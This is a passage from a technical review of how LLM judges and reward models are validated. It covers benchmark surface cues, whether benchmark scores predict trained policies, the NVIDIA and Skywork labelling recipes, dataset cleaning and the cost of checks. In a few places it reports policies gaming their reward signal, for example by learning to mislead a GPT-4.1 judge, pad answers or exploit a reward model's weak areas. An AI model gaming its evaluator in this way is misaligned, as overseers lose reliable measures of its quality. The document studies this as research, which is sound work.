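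|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |

Chen and colleagues describe this as 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. The range comes from only four of them, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses and no comparisons.

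A judge that scores 95% on RewardBench must be using more than these cues, but one that scores 65% may not be. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the room that a label set leaves for real judgement:

$$\text{validation power} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{surface}}$$

where $a_{\text{human}}$ is the agreement that people reach with the labels and $a_{\text{surface}}$ is the agreement of the best surface predictor. They correct both for chance, but raw percentages give a rough idea. Two people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons when Zheng and colleagues excluded ties. Subtracting 67.4% leaves about 14 points in which a judge can demonstrate that it responds to anything beyond form.

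RewardBench gives an advantage to judges that prefer shorter responses, a side effect of an attempt to control for length bias. Lambert and colleagues knew that reward models tend to favour long responses, so they made the correct responses about as long as the wrong ones or shorter. Chen and colleagues found that the correct response is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter response is therefore right 59.7% of the time, only 2.7 points below the surface predictor's 62.4%.

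The effect may be stronger in the Chat Hard section. About 70% of its pairs come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, where Mukherjee and Sitaram found that length alone predicts the human label 80% of the time.

PPE's coding pairs seem to have the same weakness. Frick and colleagues included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, always prefers the longer response. It scored close to 50% on four of the five tests but 31% on coding. If so, always choosing the shorter response would be right about 69% of the time on coding, more often than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in the comparison.

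RM-Bench comes closest to solving the problem. It presents each response in three styles, from plain to elaborate, and compares correct and wrong responses across styles. The correct response is sometimes plainer than the wrong one and sometimes more elaborate, so style is a poor guide to which is correct. Chen and colleagues recommend this design to others.

The surface predictor did best on MT-Bench, which uses human votes, so using human votes doesn't avoid surface cues. Chen and colleagues had predicted from their theory that human votes would be harder to reproduce than labels that follow from how a pair was built. They couldn't tell whether the theory is incomplete or the votes largely reflect a preference for length. If the votes do reflect length, a judge can match them well and still teach a policy to pad its answers.

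Artificial mistakes can also make wrong responses easier to identify. In RewardBench 2's factuality section, some of the wrong responses came from models instructed to make subtle errors. Reward models detected these more easily than errors that models made without being told to, which are the kind that judges have to detect in training.

These results don't mean that surface cues explain existing judges' scores. Chen and colleagues fitted their predictors to each benchmark's own labels, which most developers presumably don't do with a judge. When they fitted a predictor to one set and tested it on another, which was possible in only two cases, κ fell to 0.16 and 0.11, so most of the cues are specific to one benchmark. The risk is greater when a developer tunes a judge on items from the benchmark itself. *Beyond Rubrics*, for instance, uses 500 RewardBench 2 items to develop its judging guidance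 and tests on the other 1,263, so any cue found in both parts could raise the score.

### Do scores predict the trained model?

Lambert and colleagues left this question open in 2024. Frick and colleagues then tested it with nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all of them. The top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response picked at random from the ranking became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs, so the nine policies differed only in the reward model used. Chatbot Arena users compared the policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

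The table shows the resulting Arena scores beside the reward models' scores on two benchmarks. The JudgeBench scores come from Tan and colleagues, who tested four of the nine reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers | JudgeBench | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | – | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | – | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 59.4% | 1204 |
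| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | – | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | – | 1189 |
| *None (the starting model)* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 62.3% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 64.3% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 63.4% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | – | 1172 |

Four of the nine well-regarded reward models produced a policy that users liked no better than the starting model. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, came last, though the bottom four are too close to rank. Of the four reward models with a JudgeBench score, the lowest-scoring one produced the best policy. The differences are modest, since a 44-point lead on Arena's scale means winning about 56% of comparisons.

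Among these models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with a worse policy. PPE predicted the final ranking much better. Its best measure, how often a reward model agreed with individual human votes, had a correlation of 0.77 with that ranking.

The correlation of 0.77 is probably too optimistic. It rests on only nine reward models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many measures before reporting the best. Chatbot Arena users also supplied the votes for both the benchmark and the trained policies, so part of the correlation reflects the preferences of one website's users. The correlation fell slightly when the researchers adjusted the final scores for style. Frick and several co-authors had also helped build the two Athene models that ranked highest, although blind voting limits how much this could have affected the results.

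Frick and colleagues picked reward models that already scored well, so their RewardBench result can't show whether the benchmark identifies poor ones.

Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the same model, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the responses they picked was 0.87. But this test doesn't train the policy, so the policy can't learn to exploit the reward model.

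They then trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, around 60. Only reward models with scores below that range did clearly worse.

### Matching the judge to the policy

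Some high-scoring reward models were an exception and barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues had built them on a different model from the policy, for example on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct when the policy was Tülu 3, even though both descend from the same base model. Results were also worse when a reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used to train the policy. A benchmark can't reveal this mismatch because its responses come from many models, while the responses in training all come from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

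This gives DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA a good reason to build judges from their own models. But the evidence comes from much smaller reward models that output only a number, and scores on nine tasks might not reveal a bias that the judge and the policy share.

JudgeBench provides some evidence of the opposite risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct response in 64.3% of pairs written by GPT-4o, but in only 44.8% of pairs it had written itself. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 53.9% across the same two sets. Claude's mistakes were also harder for other models to spot, which explains part of its drop but probably not all of it. A judge from the same family as the policy may recognize the policy's typical responses and still miss the errors it would make itself. If so, a policy's judging score on other models' responses will overstate how well it can judge its own.

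### The gap that motivated CE-RM

Ranking accuracy also treats every error as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this is too coarse, because different errors affect policy training differently. For instance, a few errors that all favour one feature can do more damage than many random ones but lower accuracy less. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the spread of a reward model's scores affects how well it trains a policy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges with similar agreement on a fixed test set produced very different policies.

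*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), published in the Findings of the computational linguistics conference ACL, starts from the same gap between impressive benchmark scores and disappointing results in reinforcement learning. It argues that the gap exists because most work on judges has them compare responses in pairs and because researchers have put too little effort into the criteria that judges apply.

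The judging format matters because many training algorithms need a separate score for each response. If a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, scoring them one at a time takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 120. A judge may also be good at one format and poor at the other. Malik and colleagues asked LLM judges both to pick the best of four responses and to rate each one, then reported whichever format gave the higher score. A published score can therefore come from a format that the developer doesn't use in training. When rating, the judges often gave several responses the same number, and a policy would learn nothing from comparing responses with tied ratings.

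Hu and colleagues' answer is CE-RM-4B, a four-billion-parameter generative reward model that scores one response at a time. It derives criteria from the user's request and applies the same ones to every response. They trained it on only about 5,700 examples from public preference data. They report that it beat other reward models on several benchmarks, especially at picking the best of many responses, and also improved policies more in reinforcement learning, so a judge designed for training doesn't have to give up benchmark performance.

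### What a score can still establish

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling out weak judges. Malik and colleagues call a good score a prerequisite for training with reinforcement learning, but not sufficient, and their PPO results are consistent with this. A developer can use a benchmark to discard the worst candidates with little compute, then choose among the rest by training small policies with them.

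Section scores can also reveal faults that an average hides. UltraRM-13B, the reward model that Cui and colleagues trained with the help of UltraFeedback, scored 96.4% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, but on dangerous requests it scored the refusal higher only 18% of the time. A developer who saw only the chat score could have unknowingly trained a policy to comply with such requests. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its worst categories predicted the trained policy's performance slightly better than its average accuracy did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

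A benchmark can show that a model is good at a task but poor at judging it. On JudgeBench's coding questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but picked the correct program in only 64.3% of pairs. The comparison is slightly unfair because the judge had to pick correctly with the two programs shown in both orders, but the same model was better at judging mathematics than at solving it.

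Small score differences between good judges mean much less. With 350 pairs, a JudgeBench score of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Adding a second benchmark doesn't help much, because the benchmarks largely measure the same thing. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for training, scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97.

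## Which checks do developers report, and which are missing?

Developers describe safeguards against bad labels more often than they publish measurements of label quality. Of the three detailed recipes in the table below, only one comes with a figure for how often people agree with its own labels. None comes with results by language or a report that the developer retested the judge on responses from the trained policy. Developers may have run some of these checks without publishing them, so the gaps mainly limit what outsiders can know.

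### Eight checks in three recipes

The table covers the chat judges for two NVIDIA models and Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of reward models from Skywork AI. "Reported" means the developer ran the check and published the result. "Partly" means the developer described a safeguard without measuring its effect, or tested something closely related. "Not reported" means the developer doesn't mention the check in its main text on post-training and evaluation.

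| Check | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement on the pipeline's own data | Partly: score on an internal test set | Not reported | Reported: 86% of kept labels, 92% of reversed ones |
| Order swapping | Partly: balanced positions, no flip rate | Not reported | Partly: random order, no flip rate |
| Repeated judging | Partly: two scores per response, from different comparisons | Not reported | Partly: repeated votes, no consistency rate |
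| Length or style controls | Partly: length adjustment, overall RM-Bench score | Not reported | Reported: RM-Bench scores by difficulty |
| Judge unrelated to the policy | Reported: judge built from Alibaba's Qwen3 | No: judge built from Ultra | Partly: judges from several developers, some related to the test policies |
| Results by language or topic | Not reported | Not reported | Partly: objective and subjective tasks, no languages |
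| Fresh check after the policy has changed | Not reported | Partly: tests of the policy, not the judge | Not reported |
| Human evaluation of the final model | Not reported | Partly: mathematical proofs only | Not reported |

Most of the "partly" entries are safeguards. For example, randomizing the order of two responses limits the harm from position bias but doesn't show how many verdicts depend on the order. If a developer also published the flip rate (how often swapping the order changes the verdict), readers could estimate how many labels are close to arbitrary.

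Three recipes from two companies are too few to show how common each check is. Other developers have published individual checks. For example, MiniMax tested for length bias, and DeepSeek measured the effect of voting.

### What NVIDIA measured

NVIDIA trained the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano to reproduce recorded preferences, many of them from people. For each pair, the judge predicts two helpfulness scores and a ranking, and its reward in training is

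$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1}-G_{h1}| - |P_{h2}-G_{h2}| - |P_r-G_r|$$

Each $P$ is the judge's prediction and each $G$ is the recorded value. The subscripts $h1$, $h2$ and $r$ stand for the first response's helpfulness, the second response's helpfulness and the ranking. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the judge breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the recorded helpfulness scores are 4 and 2 and the recorded ranking is 2, a judge that predicts 4, 3 and 3 gets a reward of −2.

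NVIDIA could therefore have published an agreement rate with human labels. Instead, *Nemotron 3 Nano* plots the judge's performance on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal validation set, which rose steadily on all three during training. NVIDIA doesn't describe there what the internal set contains. If its pairs came from the same sources as the training data, they contain other models' responses, and a good score on them wouldn't establish that the judge is accurate on Nano's own responses.

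To control for position bias, NVIDIA arranges Nano's 16 responses to a prompt in a ring and has the judge compare each one only with the next, rather than comparing every pair. Each response appears first in one comparison and second in another, and its reward is the average of its two scores. If the judge always adds half a point to the response it reads first, every reward rises by a quarter point and the bias cancels out.

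But the judge never compares the same pair in both orders, so this design can't show how often swapping the order would change its verdict. The two scores for a response also come from comparisons with two different other responses, so a difference between the scores doesn't measure the judge's reliability.

The judge can't declare a tie either. When two responses get the same helpfulness score, NVIDIA separates them using the judge's ranking, which is on a scale of 1 to 6 with no middle value. Two responses that both score 4 become 4.5 and 3.5 if the judge ranks the first slightly ahead, even though a person might have called them equal.

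NVIDIA's length control is also a safeguard. During this stage, Nano's outputs quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning that precedes an answer. NVIDIA doesn't regard this as reward hacking because the judge is given only the final answer. It added a length bonus to the judge's scores of 1 to 5, so that the shortest answer to a prompt gets 0.5 points more than the longest, and did the same for the reasoning. The shortest answer and the shortest reasoning each get another 0.5 if the judge's score for that response is high compared with the other 15 responses. Outputs became 30% shorter with no loss of accuracy.

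This controls the length of the policy's answers whether or not the judge favours long ones. It doesn't measure the judge's length bias, and a strong bias could outweigh the adjustment. RM-Bench tests whether style leads a judge to choose the wrong answer, but the overall score can rise simply because the judge gets better at identifying correct answers.

NVIDIA evaluated the finished model's conversational ability with benchmarks, including Arena-Hard-V2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy learned to mislead the same judge on the same benchmark, so a high score on it is weak evidence that people would like the model's answers.

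### The larger model

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA replaced this judge with one built from Ultra itself. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* refers readers to the report on the mid-sized *Nemotron 3 Super* for the training method. It doesn't restate the safeguards for order and length, though NVIDIA may well have kept them.

NVIDIA tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks between rounds of chat training to find its weaknesses. This is the closest any of the three recipes comes to a fresh check after the policy has changed. It could catch a bad habit that the judge had encouraged, if the benchmark scores don't come from a judge with the same preferences, but NVIDIA doesn't explain how it scored the benchmarks. The tests also don't show whether the judge's individual verdicts became less accurate as the policy's responses changed. NVIDIA could find that out only by having people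 or another trusted source label a sample of the new responses.

NVIDIA checked other parts of Ultra much more strictly. It ran two benchmarks of agent tasks, PinchBench and ProfBench, only once, on the final model, and didn't use them to monitor training or choose between versions. Human experts graded Ultra's proofs for several mathematics competitions, awarding it 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 116 of 120 on the Putnam competition.

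NVIDIA even reports what caused its crashes. Of the software failures during reinforcement learning, 56% came from the systems that generate text and 36% from the environments in which the model runs code and uses tools. But NVIDIA doesn't count or describe the failures that remained after it switched to a judge that reasons. So a general lack of detail can't explain why it reports so little about the judge's accuracy.

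### How Skywork AI combined people and judges

Skywork AI started from labels that already existed. It collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and language models had written prompts or responses in over 99% of them. The company then used people and judges to find the pairs with wrong or unclear labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes two stages, and people took part only in the first:

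1. **Describing the pair.** Language models recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what qualities the user would want. They also wrote a short guideline for labelling that particular pair.
2. **Human labelling.** Annotators chose the better response using the description and the guideline, which they could correct. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could also consult language models about the choice, but had to make the final decision themselves.
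3. **Finding weak spots.** The team trained a reward model on pairs that judges had labelled and tested it on the pairs that people had labelled. It then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. **Guided judging.** Several language models labelled the pairs found in this search. Their prompt contained up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples. Each model voted several times, with the two responses in random order, and the team then combined the votes across models.

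The number of new pairs retrieved in the third step depends on $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the label chosen by people:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8\,(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the reward model gets wrong leads to eight similar pairs. A pair that it gets right leads to four at a probability of 0.6 and to one at 0.9. Most of the labelling effort therefore goes to the kinds of comparison that the reward model gets wrong.

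Skywork AI repeated this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. In the second stage, it automatically filtered the remaining tens of millions using the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair could keep its original label if the model trained on verified pairs agreed with it and either the other reward model or the judges did too. This left 26 million pairs for training. The team discarded the other 14 million, but reversed the labels of some of them for an experimental version.

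The human labelling effort was small. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. At the stated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the total would be at most about $82,000, not counting the unpaid time several of the paper's authors spent labelling pairs.

### What the human labels added

To test the value of human involvement, the team had judges and reward models filter the same data over eight rounds without any human-labelled examples. The resulting reward model averaged about 74 on a group of benchmarks. The average was 79 with human guidance, and 83 when the team also added the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

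The resources available to the annotators also mattered. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each set.

| Annotators' resources | Gain in average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Conversation and responses only | 0.4 |
| Plus the description and guideline | 1.1 |
| Plus search engines, language models and the full protocol | 3.2 |

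Reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before this experiment, so the first gain may only reflect a difference between the sets. The last gain is too large to explain that way. A quick human comparison without tools may therefore be a poor standard for checking a judge, especially on factual questions and code.

### How good is the check?

Skywork AI tested the automatic filter by comparing random samples of its decisions with human judgements. People agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. When the team used two of its older reward models as the filter instead, agreement fell to 69–72% for kept labels and 57–61% for reversed ones.

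This is the strongest published check among the three recipes because it uses the pipeline's own labels, including those that no person had seen before. The paper doesn't give the sample sizes, so the margin of error is unknown. If the 86% agreement rate holds for all 26 million kept pairs, people would disagree with about one label in seven, or more than three million labels.

The human labels were also not fully independent of the judges. The judges followed the same general protocol as the annotators, and language models had drafted the guideline for each pair. The annotators could also consult GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all of which served as judges. A guideline that overvalued detail, for example, could lead annotators and judges to the same wrong answer and so raise their agreement.

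The choice of pairs probably also raised agreement. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. That makes sense for building a training set, but agreement on these pairs is weak evidence of how the judges would do on the comparisons people find hardest.

The high agreement rates that Skywork AI cites can't alone establish that its filter reduces systematic bias, because the remaining disagreements could all favour the same kind of response. RM-Bench provides better evidence. On its hardest comparisons, where the wrong response has the more appealing style, the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for an older Skywork model of the same size. The newer model scored 95.0% when the styles matched, so style still caused some errors.

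The team also removed training pairs that overlapped with benchmark prompts, which makes these scores more credible. It reported agreement separately for objective and subjective tasks, but not by language, although about 5% of the pairs weren't in English.

Finally, the team trained small policies with its reward models. These policies did better on chat benchmarks than policies trained with the older Skywork models, but LLM judges score those benchmarks. The paper's human evaluation covers the reward models. People agreed with the best one on 81.2% of a separate set of comparisons, and with GPT-4o on 74.3%. Nobody reports asking people to compare the finished policies.

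### Checking public datasets after release

When a developer releases its preference pairs, outsiders can check them. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five public datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They used a separate reward model, FsfairX, to score both responses in every pair. In the first four datasets, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The rate was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to recognize.

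It would be a mistake to conclude that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. The reward model makes mistakes too, and each of them can look like an error in the label. Suppose that a share $a$ of the labels is correct, that the reward model is right about a share $b$ of the pairs, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{A+b-1}{2b-1}$$

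For an agreement rate $A$ of 75%, the share of wrong labels depends heavily on how accurate the reward model is:

| Accuracy of the reward model | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 100% | 25% |

FsfairX is far from perfect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that it scored 84.7 on RewardBench and 70.5 on RM-Bench, and agreed with 63.1% of the human votes in PPE. The last figure understates its accuracy because people often disagree with one another on such votes.

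The assumption that errors are independent could also fail. If the labeller and the reward model both favour longer responses, they will agree on wrong labels, and the true error rate will be higher than the formula gives. FsfairX was trained on preference data pooled from eight sources, which may include some of the audited pairs, and this would also raise agreement. When two responses are equally good, there is no correct label, so a disagreement doesn't mean that the labeller or the reward model made an error.

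People rated the responses in HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. Both datasets fell in the 70–80% range, so the audit doesn't show that judge labels are worse than human ones. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some choices were arbitrary or involved nearly identical responses, and they question the averaging of HelpSteer's separate ratings into a single score.

Djuhera and colleagues got similar main results with a second reward model. That makes it less likely that the disagreement comes from a quirk of FsfairX, although two reward models can share a bias. An audit like this is most useful for finding pairs that people should check. To estimate an error rate, a person would still have to label a random sample of both the confirmed and the disputed pairs.

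A high confirmation rate also doesn't make a dataset good for general training. DPO on Code-Preference-Pairs barely changed a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks, from 50.1 to 50.2. The model's score on a programming test rose from 57.9 to 70.7, but its scores on several reasoning and common-sense tests fell. Training on TuluDPO, which has more disputed labels but covers many more kinds of task, raised the average to 54.0.

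### Does cleaning the labels help?

Djuhera and colleagues used their annotations to build a dataset, UltraMix, from the best pairs in all five. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. They found that selecting pairs by the reward model's scores alone, or by prompt quality alone, wasn't enough. UltraMix also has a different mixture of tasks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing wrong labels.

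In a more direct test, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Some methods flag labels that a judge or several reward models reject, while others select pairs by features such as prompt complexity. Each method then removes the doubtful pairs or reverses their labels.

Yeh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each cleaned dataset, first by imitating the chosen responses and then with DPO. Another reward model scored the trained model's responses. These are the average scores for some of the methods, where higher is better:

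| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse those pairs | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

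Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average score of all 13 methods on all four datasets. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead made the model worse than no cleaning on three of the datasets. Reversing labels based on GPT-4o alone made it worse on all four, so developers who correct old labels with a newer judge could make their models worse.

Skywork AI's experience seems to contradict this, since its reward model improved when the team added pairs with reversed labels. The quality of the filter probably explains the difference. People agreed with 92% of the reversals made by Skywork AI's final filter but only about 60% of those made by its older reward models. If a filter is right about 60% of the time, about 40% of the labels it reverses will be wrong. Removing the rejected pairs instead leaves less data but adds no new errors.

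Cleaning helped least on UltraFeedback, the dataset with GPT-4's labels. Only three of the 13 methods raised the average score there, and the best raised it by 0.14. The reward models may have shared GPT-4's preferences and so missed some of its mistakes, or UltraFeedback may have had fewer clear mistakes to find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the benefit on the other datasets may not come from removing wrong labels. Keeping only the most complex prompts, a method that ignores the labels, also raised the average score on three of the four datasets. It beat majority-vote removal on Anthropic-HH (76% against 71%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (78% against 77%) when measured instead by the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the new model or called a tie.

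A reward model, rather than people, scored these models' responses. If its preferences were similar to those of the six reward models that cleaned the data, the results would favour majority voting. The share of wins and ties is also hard to interpret because a model that tied every comparison would score 100%. Yeh and Li still give developers reasonable grounds to prefer removal to reversal and several models to one.

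### What a missing check can tell an outsider

The absence of a check from a technical report doesn't prove that the developer skipped it. How strongly it points that way depends on how often developers publish the checks they make. Suppose that a share $c$ of developers make a certain check, and that a share $r$ of those publish it. Among the developers that publish nothing about it, the share that made the check is

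$$\frac{c\,(1-r)}{c\,(1-r) + (1-c)}$$

If 80% of developers run the check but only 30% of those report it, then 74% of the developers that don't report it still ran it. If 90% report it, the figure falls to 29%. Nobody knows the real values of $c$ and $r$ for any of the eight checks, but $r$ should be higher for checks that take a sentence to report and for developers that describe the rest of their work in detail, as NVIDIA does.

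Developers may leave a check out of a report because they covered it elsewhere, as NVIDIA may have done by referring to an earlier report for its judge's training method. They may also have lacked the money to run the check. Skywork AI writes that its budget didn't allow a rigorous assessment of the pairs with reversed labels, although it did compare a sample of them with human judgements. Cost also kept it from using the strongest reasoning models to label data at scale.

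Secrecy is another reason for gaps in what developers report. Djuhera and colleagues write that developers of closed models often keep their preference data private because of licensing restrictions or intellectual property concerns. A developer may also keep an internal test set private so that nobody trains on it.

Licensing and the need to protect a test set explain why developers don't release data better than they explain why developers don't publish results. A developer could report its sample size, the share of labels that people agreed with and the share of verdicts that flipped without releasing any prompts or responses. A poor result might embarrass the developer, though, and a detailed list of a judge's weaknesses could reveal something about how the developer trains its models.

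## What would an adequate validity check involve, and what would it cost?

An adequate check involves comparing a random sample of the pipeline's own judge labels with independent human labels, testing the judge for specific biases, and training a small model on the labels to see what it learns from them. A basic comparison with human labels costs about $900, but separate results for ten subgroups, with three experts labeling each pair, could cost more than $200,000. There is no agreed standard for such a check, but recent guidance and statistical work cover most of the steps.

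### The procedure

1. Define the quality that the labels should measure. "Better" could mean more accurate, more complete or more pleasant to read, and nobody can call a verdict wrong until the developer chooses. Criteria that a program can check belong in code, as *The Stability Trap* (2026) recommends. The developer can also compare the judge's overall verdicts with its scores on the written criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the share of the verdict that those scores explain "schematic adherence". A low share exposes a judge that departs from its own rubric.

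2. Draw a random sample of pairs from the pipeline. This catches a judge that does well on a benchmark but badly on the policy's own responses. If the judge scores responses live, the developer has to log some of them with their scores. Hard cases are useful too, but they belong in a separate set because they would distort the overall agreement rate.

3. Collect independent labels from people, or from experts where the subject demands it. Before that, the developer should run the judge on the sample several times and in both orders, which costs very little and exposes unstable verdicts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends the same sequence, with consistency first and agreement with people second. The annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdict, and they need a way to record a tie. Their labels expose mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

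4. Edit some responses and judge them again. Padding and extra formatting should leave the verdict alone, while a new factual error or a missing caveat should change it, so the developer needs to report both rates. This step can catch a bias that the judge shares with the annotators. If both favour long answers, they will agree with each other, and only the padded versions will reveal the problem.

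5. Report the results by language, topic and other subgroups, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, tested whether judges could stand in for people who rate the safety of chatbot conversations. Four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. Three of the four, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed when the researchers used only the Latinx annotators' ratings. Results by the model that wrote the response can reveal self-preference, but they take a lot of human labels. *Play Favorites* (2025) used more than 5,000 prompts and responses with expert annotations to separate favouritism from real differences in quality.

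6. Train small policies on the same pairs with judge labels, human labels and random labels, and have people compare the results. This catches errors that affect few labels but spread through the policy's writing. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used this three-way design to test labels from a probe. With DPO, the probe's labels produced a worse policy than the original labels but a clearly better one than random labels. Without the random labels, a developer can't tell whether a small gap means that the new labels are good or that the labels hardly matter.

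7. Repeat the check as the policy changes. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge overrates, so a judge that was accurate on early responses may fail on later ones. A new version of the judge also calls for a new check, as the title of Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, suggests.

### How many labels?

If the judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

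$$E = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{E^2}$$

In Banerjee and colleagues' check, the judge agreed with one of the researchers on 76% of 50 helpfulness comparisons. The margin of error is about 12 points, so the true rate could be between 64% and 88%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would require 683 pairs, assuming 80% agreement, and would cost about $890 at their estimate of $1.30 per human label.

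Each subgroup needs its own sample if the developer wants the same precision for each. It is also better to have several people label each pair than one, because their labels show how much people disagree. Expert labels cost more still. The table assumes $10 per label, but a specialist checking a long medical or legal answer could easily charge more.

| Design | Labels | Cost at $1.30 | Cost at $10 |
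|---|---|---|---|
| One overall result, one person per pair | 683 | $888 | $6,830 |
| One overall result, three people per pair | 2,049 | $2,664 | $20,490 |
| Ten subgroups, one person per pair | 6,830 | $8,879 | $68,300 |
| Ten subgroups, three people per pair | 20,490 | $26,637 | $204,900 |

A developer can save a lot by accepting a wider margin for subgroups. Doubling the margin to 6 points cuts the sample to 171 pairs per subgroup. All ten subgroups would then need 1,710 pairs, which would cost about $2,220 with one person per pair.

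Measuring how well a judge catches rare errors takes more labels than the formula suggests. In Jain and colleagues' study, about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that rate, a random sample of 683 items would contain about 51 invalid ones. If the judge rejected a quarter of those, the margin of error on its rejection rate would be 12 percentage points. This is a good reason to collect a separate set of bad outputs.

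The edits and the small policies add to the cost. If three people confirm that each of 300 edits has the intended effect, that adds 900 judgements, or about $1,170 at the lower price. Training is more expensive because 683 human labels are too few to train a useful comparison policy. Ten thousand would cost $13,000, unless the developer can reuse an existing human-labelled dataset and have the judge relabel it, as Google's researchers did in 2023. Comparing the judge-label policy with each of the other two takes about 385 human verdicts per comparison for a 5-point margin of error, or roughly $1,000 in total. Larger experiments cost much more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* estimates that evaluating all its combinations of models, methods and baselines would take about 20,000 human judgements.

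A validity check can be expensive compared with LLM labelling but cheap compared with a large laboratory's spending on human preference data. Banerjee and colleagues' judge could label about 98,000 pairs for $1,000, and even the basic check would nearly double that cost. But Lambert estimated that Meta spent at least $10–20 million on human preference data for one model, and the most expensive design in the table costs about 1–2% of that. A frontier laboratory could therefore pay to check every subgroup, though a small team may have to choose a few.

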